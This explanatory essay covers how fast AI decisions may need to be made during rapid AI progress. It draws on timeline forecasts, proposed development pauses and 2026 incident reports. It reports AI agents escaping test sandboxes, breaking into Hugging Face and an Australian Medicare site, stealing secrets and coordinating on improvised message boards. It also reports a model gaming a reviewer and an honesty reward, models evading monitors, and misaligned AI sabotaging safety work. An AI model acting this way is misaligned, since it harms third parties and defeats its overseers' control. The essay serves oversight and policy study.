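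The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI outperforms human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, about nine months later. They meant the scenario as an illustration, and for a while they expected a later date. In a forecast given in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work was 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to after 2050.

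In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast forward again in November 2026. They all expect an automated AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both happen, they will be less than a year apart.

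These forecasts have moved a lot. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of an automated AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent. The forecasts changed mainly because of one report about one company. The forecasters were right to respond to new evidence, but anyone planning around their dates should allow for another large revision. Forethought argues that nobody can wait until the uncertainty is resolved, because by then there will be time only for crude, hurried responses.

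The disagreement partly concerns which research skills AI will learn quickly. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), adapts the *AI 2027* authors' model. In this version, AI quickly learns skills that a test can check, but it learns more slowly to judge whether a good test score reflects anything valuable. If that judgment improves at a sixth of the rate in the original model, AI that beats top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The post has had few readers and the one-sixth figure is a guess, but the distinction matters for safety work, where people often can't tell quickly whether a method has succeeded.

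### How much of a lead a company can spend

Some plans include an estimate of how long a leading company could pause its work on stronger AI before its rivals catch up. If the company is three months ahead, it can pause for three months, and a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months could then last 15.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described several scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). A careful company without much government help might have a lead of two to nine months to use for safety work. There might be one to three years if the US government made gaining time a national priority, and ten years with a strong international agreement.

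Actual leads are near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Cotra expected the leading companies to be within a month of each other when crunch time began. A company acting alone would therefore gain a few weeks or months, and American companies acting together might gain up to a year.

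### How fast AI research was moving in late 2026

None of these estimates measures the length of crunch time directly, because nobody has fully automated AI research. But the companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI already speeds up that research.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

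The company's November figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), show that its agents improved rapidly but that their success rates varied widely by task. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help an estimated 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. A research project needs many kinds of task, so the ones agents do worst can delay the whole project.

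A small team of outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

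Experts disagree. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organization Epoch AI, expects much slower progress. Forethought gives his median year for full automation of remote work as 2045.

There is stronger evidence about when crunch time might begin than about how long it would last. If the pace of research at one company doubles, a year's progress takes six months, but that doesn't tell us whether the pace will double again.

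### Turning AI labour toward safety

If AI can do most of the research that makes AI stronger, it may also be able to do much of the research that makes AI safe. Cotra's plan is to redirect as much AI labour as possible from making AI stronger to making it safe when crunch time begins. Each generation of AIs would study how to align the next, meaning how to give it the goals people intend. The AIs would also find and fix weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems, design defenses against engineered diseases, and help governments negotiate.

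OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their published safety plans, according to Cotra. OpenAI gives it as one reason for building an automated researcher.

The plan works only if people notice the window in time and it lasts at least six months or a year, even if nobody slows down. AIs must also become good at the necessary work before they become too powerful to control. Cotra concedes that the plan fails if AI goes from ordinary to superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, because people probably wouldn't notice until too late.

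Even if crunch time were long, AI might be superb at AI research but poor at everything else, so people would know they had six months left but have no useful help. Cotra is fairly hopeful that AI could help with technical safety research, much of which resembles ordinary AI research, and less hopeful about policy, philosophy and negotiation. People could have the AIs improve their own weak areas first, but that would use up some of the available time.

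Recognizing when the window has opened is already proving difficult. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Research was not yet fully automated, so the window as Cotra defines it had not opened. But if a similar disagreement lasted from July to November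 after it opened, it would use up about a third of a 12-month window.

Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies won't carry it out. They have not said what share of their AI labour they would move to safety, and each would fear falling behind. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. Companies could agree to use half their computing power for safety, but the agreement might break antitrust law, and inspectors would struggle to decide which projects counted as safety work.

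### Getting honest work from an AI nobody fully trusts

The AIs doing the safety work might be misaligned. An AI seeking power could do alignment research badly on purpose, or make its successors loyal to itself.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that this problem is worst for alignment research and milder for work such as biodefense. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a disease would have a reason to weaken their defenses against it. It would also have a reason to do a bad job of helping people think clearly, since clear thinking might lead them to realize that it was misaligned. Cotra's argument is convincing if the AI is already plotting. Still, people can test directly whether a new face mask or vaccine works, whereas a flaw in an alignment method might not show up until the next AI was in use.

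One response, which researchers call "control", is to arrange the work so that a misaligned AI can be useful but can't do serious harm. For example, a weaker AI that they trust more might check everything a stronger one writes. Cotra is reasonably optimistic that such methods will work on early AIs that do research but are not yet vastly smarter than people.

Checking everything would slow down the safety research people are relying on, but if they check too little, they may hand over control without knowing it. They would have to decide how much checking is enough while rivals were using the same AIs at full speed.

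### What has to be ready

Kennedy could order a blockade within days because the ships were already in position. The equivalent preparations for an AI crunch time are less visible, and several would take months to arrange.

Companies could gradually raise the share of their computing power that goes to safety, so that crunch time would not require a sudden reversal. Cotra would also like them to report their best internal test results every three months, even if they have released nothing, and to disclose how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, so that outsiders could see a change coming.

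Foundations that pay for safety research would need a way to spend large sums quickly. When Cotra gave the interview, a grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through two to four layers of approval, starting with a junior employee. That would be a poor way to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on AI labour in a month. The price of AI labour could also rise just when foundations wanted to buy it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A foundation could protect itself against rising prices by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them. But a leading AI company might refuse to sell access to its best models at any price.

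Physical goods need the earliest start. An AI might design an excellent face mask in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of them. Cotra therefore suggests that people specialize now in work that AI will be slow to take over, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

The advice for people in AI safety without technical jobs is nearly the opposite. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most of them are working on plans that can't succeed within 6 to 12 months, and should switch to persuading companies or governments to slow down. That follows if the short forecasts are right, but if Erdil is right, many of the slower plans would have time to work, and it would be a mistake for everyone to switch.

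### A wait of 60 to 90 days

People could also lengthen the window. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation. Amodei opposes a full pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and because of the benefits AI could bring.

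One proposal is to make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified government agency could later extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI from building its own successors, one after another, without human involvement or understanding. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one.

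Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Parekh adds that safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait. For two weeks, then, the company's best AI can work on safety but not on making stronger AI, which is a small version of Cotra's plan. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. This partly answers Cotra's worry that companies would redirect nothing, although people are easier to count than AI labour.

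### Four cycles or seven

The formula for counting design-test cycles gives a rough idea of what such a wait would allow. Suppose a safety team has 90 days with a new model and spends 7 of them agreeing on a plan. Each cycle takes 20 days: 10 for thinking, writing code and studying results, and 10 for running experiments. The team could complete four cycles in the remaining 83 days.

Now suppose that AI cuts the 10 days of thinking to 1, while the experiments still take 10. A cycle then takes 11 days, and seven fit. The team thinks ten times as fast but completes less than twice as many cycles, because the experiments take up almost all the time. Even if thinking took no time, only eight cycles would fit. With 1 day of thinking and the experiments halved to 5 days, 13 would fit.

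The table gives the number of complete cycles for waits of different lengths.

| Length of wait | 7 days to plan, 20-day cycle | 7 days to plan, 11-day cycle | Plan ready, 20-day cycle | Plan ready, 11-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 days | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

With a 14-day wait, the team completes a cycle only if it has both a finished plan and fast AI help. If checking the AI's work adds 5 days to each 11-day cycle, the team completes five cycles in the 90-day wait instead of seven.

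Cotra's analysis of Anthropic includes a similar calculation for AI research as a whole. AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace on its own. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the figure at Anthropic at around ten, and the company's staff informally report about twelve.

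By Cotra's rule, ten times the labour makes software research about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten), compared with 1.8 times in the example above. The rule gives a larger speedup because it assumes clever researchers can get more out of each experiment, while the example fixes experiments at 10 days. Safety work could resemble either case. An AI might find a test that takes an hour instead of a week, but some dangerous behavior may appear only after long use.

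### Would the wait be long enough?

The critics mostly accept the idea of a wait but think this one is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest model from the *AI 2027* team to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research would continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but this proposal would not provide that much time.

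Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches similar figures but responds more favorably. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the automated AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls this helpful but would like a longer wait. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company would continue.

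In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects more strongly. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares AI companies to drivers in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offer to slow down slightly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's general safety standard badly inadequate. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation had also drawn the opposite complaint, of hype and "regulatory capture", in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

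The calculations by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock show how much later powerful AI would arrive, not how much people would learn about each model before it helped build the next. For learning about a model, 90 days is considerably better than none. But how much people learn also depends on how much the wait slows development. If the previous model helps the company finish another one during the wait, the safety team will have two new models to study at once.

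Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices, and would try to coordinate with China while continuing to build. Lifland thinks reaching that point would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

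## Which AI decisions would have to be made in days?

A wait of 60 to 90 days helps only with decisions that can be postponed. If an AI agent is inside another company's network, someone has to stop it within hours. If a government finds such an intruder in its own systems, it may have days to decide whether a rival sent it. Several intrusions by AI agents came to light in 2026. The companies responsible could stop their tests within hours of finding the problem, but they took between 11 days and about seven months to find it.

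### A missile crisis in 31 hours

In their Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. Kennedy decides how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

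The arithmetic is mostly right. Thirteen days are 312 hours, and a tenth of that is 31.2. The 20 minutes is harder to match, because it implies that Kennedy really took 3 hours and 20 minutes. About 11 hours passed between the start of Khrushchev's broadcast on 27 October and the telegram carrying Kennedy's reply, and a tenth of that is 66 minutes. The six days before Kennedy's speech would shrink to about 15 hours, less than the 24 hours that Robert Kennedy thought would have led to a riskier choice.

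MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time. But AI could speed up research without speeding up human thinking, conversation or election calendars. They therefore offer a second version of the example, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, so officials have a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

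The 31-hour figure can mislead, because faster research doesn't shorten every crisis. The length of the 1962 crisis depended partly on how fast ships crossed the Atlantic and crews assembled launchers, and better scientists could not have sped up either by much. Ten times as much invention might instead bring ten times as many crises, each about as long as before. Ten thirteen-day crises a year, instead of one, would take up to 130 days, more than a third of the year, and some would overlap. A committee that takes up most of the president's day could not handle so many.

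Some dangers, though, develop too quickly for anyone to convene a committee. On 11 July 2026, an OpenAI agent uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts the upload at 4:35 a.m. Universal Time. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server disclosed its internal settings. By 5:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the stolen credentials were on a message board that other agents could read.

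### Four kinds of short deadline

Four decisions about AI plausibly have to be made within hours or days.

- Containing a system that has entered outside networks: It can gain more access every hour.
- Halting or continuing a training run: A model may be learning bad habits, and further training can reinforce them.
- Releasing, withholding or withdrawing a model: The pressure before a release comes mainly from competition. After a release, users may already be suffering harm.
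- Telling another government: It may find the intrusion first and draw its own conclusions.

Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can restart a test or training run that it stopped unnecessarily, but it cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them. The blockade appealed to Kennedy because he could still bomb later, and stopping a test also leaves other options open.

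### The intrusions of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them with reduced safeguards in "sandboxes", computers meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, used the server to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

Anthropic's cases began with human error. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models then attacked real organizations while working on exercises about fictional ones.

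An OpenAI agent looking up statistics for an internal evaluation kept running into blocks. It got around them and accessed non-public files behind an Australian Medicare statistics website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

| Intrusion | Date of event | Company found it | Victim learned from the company | Public disclosure |
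|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April onward | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | By September | September |
| Australian Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |

Australia's government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, counting from the date given in TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, that it had not known about the breach until an internal review in August. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent might also have reached three other government systems, and that OpenAI had taken "way too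 long" to inform his government.

OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day it noticed the activity behind the Hugging Face case. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began shutting down test runs at 17:37. But in those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research network.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders took the overloaded package server offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling that incident did not understand the message board's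 significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight.

This resembles September 1962, when reports of missiles near San Cristóbal existed but had not reached the people who could act on them. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and not resumed it until it understood what the agents were doing, it would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Stopping would have delayed some testing.

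Anthropic moved faster, partly because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. But its search of 141,006 test runs missed a fourth incident, because the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and then searched about 481 million records.

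Publishing details quickly can help other companies find problems of their own. Helen Toner of Georgetown University asked OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

### Pausing a training run or pulling a model

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. The company went back to a copy saved before the behavior appeared and changed the training tasks.

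A larger repair took longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than reviewers could check them. In April the company froze changes to those tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty. After the July discoveries, it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a new monitor. People can decide to stop in an afternoon, but they may need time for technical work before they can sensibly start again.

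Developers also need to know what is running before they can stop it. On 25 July, six days after the alert, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

Release decisions rarely have such a natural deadline. In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to publish the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it worried about misuse. Companies can also release a model with restrictions. Anthropic lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, while ordinary customers get Claude Fable 5 with safeguards.

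Developers have less time to decide once a released model misbehaves. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively, and three days later the company began restoring the previous version. This was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, the faulty version would have stayed in circulation.

### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

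On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner was one of the four directors who made the decision. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company and had the legal authority to fire him.

By Monday the board had named a second interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

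Five days were enough to remove OpenAI's leader, organize a revolt and negotiate a settlement, but a law firm's review of whether the board had been right lasted until March 2024. The review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous AI, but better evidence about the limits of a board's authority. The directors had the formal power to decide, but they gave employees and investors little explanation and had not secured the support of the people they needed. Kennedy spent the last days before his speech securing that kind of support. A board that ordered a halt to a profitable training run would depend on engineers to carry out the order, and on investors not to hire those engineers to continue the work elsewhere.

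### What a photograph could settle

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers took one morning to conclude from photographs that there were missiles in Cuba. The photographs did not show why Khrushchev had sent them, and the ExComm never properly settled that question. Similarly, investigators can often establish quickly that an AI model broke into a computer, but they need much longer to work out why, and whether it would do so again.

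The answer can change a lot during an investigation, as Anthropic's did. On 30 July the company described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were simulated. In September, after further tests, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

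In one test, investigators restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The investigators also reran a newer research model that had stopped by itself once it recognized a real target. Anthropic had found that encouraging in July, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

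The first explanation was falsely reassuring, and it was the only one available in the first week. Fortunately, Anthropic had already stopped its tests, which it could do without knowing why the models had misbehaved. A decision to resume training or release a model would have relied much more on that explanation.

Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models' behavior is very unlikely, but lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the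 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But more access does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. METR later spent weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

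The evidence may also become harder to interpret. Companies now rely heavily on monitors, often other AI models, that check an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

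The Chinese news site ifeng reports some of their figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

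Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These results come from models following instructions in a test with safeguards turned off, so they do not show how often a model would try this in ordinary use. But they suggest that the lack of an alarm is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

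The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing it down, and that later training can increase the model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

In October 1962, Kennedy could order another reconnaissance flight and have better pictures the next day. An AI company can collect millions more records overnight, but they may not help if its models reason without writing their reasoning down.

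### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to the New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next day, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a channel. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

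The public statements left out most of the details needed to make the channel work. Before the summit, TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) noted that nobody had said which agencies would run it or which incidents would trigger a message. The announcements afterward also gave few details. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It is unclear whether the November dialogue settled any of these points. Before the 1963 hotline opened, a written agreement covered its equipment, languages and delivery.

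An incident in spring 2026 showed why such a line could matter. According to TechSpot's sources, a chatbot's mistake led an intelligence report to wrongly suggest that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. Armed Americans were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report again and realized that AI had written part of it. A call to Beijing might have exposed the mistake, but only if the Americans had been willing to reveal their suspicion and to believe the answer.

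An attack that an agent launched without orders would be even harder to explain. American and Chinese security experts have proposed a dedicated military hotline for such cases, so that neither country mistakes an accident for a deliberate strike. Neither government had publicly backed the idea before the summit.

The Hugging Face case shows that the caller might not know both companies are investigating the same incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later the two companies compared credentials, a server name and an account on another service, and realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

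If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had used the new channel on 17 July to ask whether an American system was responsible, Washington could have sincerely denied it and been wrong. Dobrynin did the same in 1962, when he assured Robert Kennedy that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba. A false denial would have made the true explanation harder to believe later.

Even a prompt and honest message would need proof. A company could show the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, but a government that had ordered an attack could forge such records and blame a runaway AI. Genuine records might also reveal secrets about the model, so the sender would want to withhold some of them. Some cases would also fall between an ordered attack and a runaway AI. For example, Anthropic told its models to break into a fictional target, and they broke into real companies that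 no one had told them to attack.

The two governments could make this easier by agreeing in advance on what evidence to exchange and who would examine it. They would also have to make sure that companies detected and reported intrusions in time, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an intrusion that the responsible company won't discover for two months.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

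Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents within a fixed time.

| Place | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Limits in a voluntary code that supports the AI Act |

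These limits start when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion sometime in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay, but not the six weeks or more that passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. The rules also require the company to report to its own regulators, who may be in a different country from the victim.

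In California, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that entered a foreign government's website and hurt nobody might not count as reportable. The strongest argument for these deadlines is that they settle whether to tell anyone, at a time when the company's lawyers and managers have reasons to wait.

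### Rehearsals and written plans

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which officials and companies talked through an invented emergency. It held another that September and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. Researchers have also run *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about rival AI developers. In a 2024 report on 43 sessions, its facilitators said that races between the players had repeatedly become destabilizing and that cooperation between rivals was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

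These exercises can reveal gaps, such as a missing telephone number or two officials who each think the other is in charge, but there is little evidence about whether they improve decisions in a real emergency. The game's findings are the impressions of the people who ran it. Players may also take risks in a game that they would otherwise avoid.

To address gaps exposed by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI is writing a list, ranked by severity, of behaviors such as agents coordinating without permission that staff must report to more senior people. Without such a list, the on-call staff on 27 June had to judge for themselves whether an improvised message board was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI will also specify who can pause a system, isolate it, notify victims and approve a restart.

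The plan for the fastest cases has to work without waiting for a person. Anthropic now runs a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and then alerts someone. When the company replayed its incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterward missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The replay results are encouraging but limited, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

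### Who would sit on the committee

Plans like these give a few people the power to act quickly, which is also the main objection to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that in an intelligence explosion, whoever controls superintelligent AI could use it to take over. An emergency committee that could shut down one company's models and exempt another's would be very useful to someone attempting a takeover. The committee's members would also have a reason to prolong the emergency, because they would keep their powers until it ended.

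Small groups may also leave out the people who know most. The OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May were not advising the leaders who responded in July. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. In a crisis, many of those facts will be known by junior engineers, outside evaluators and the victims, who would not normally be included in the group.

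A company could let any on-call employee stop a test or a training run for a few days, but require a wider group, including outsiders, to approve restarting it. That would spread the urgent power among many people and leave more time for the decision to restart, which needs more knowledge. This is better than relying on a larger committee, which would be slower and might still not include the right engineer.

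The same division is harder to apply to governments. Halting a whole industry for a week could cost billions of dollars, so legislatures are unlikely to let a junior official order it. If a president or a small council holds that power, the law can at least make each order expire unless the legislature renews it, and require the council to keep a record. Kennedy's tapes eventually corrected the false account of his committee's work, but the public waited about two decades for them.
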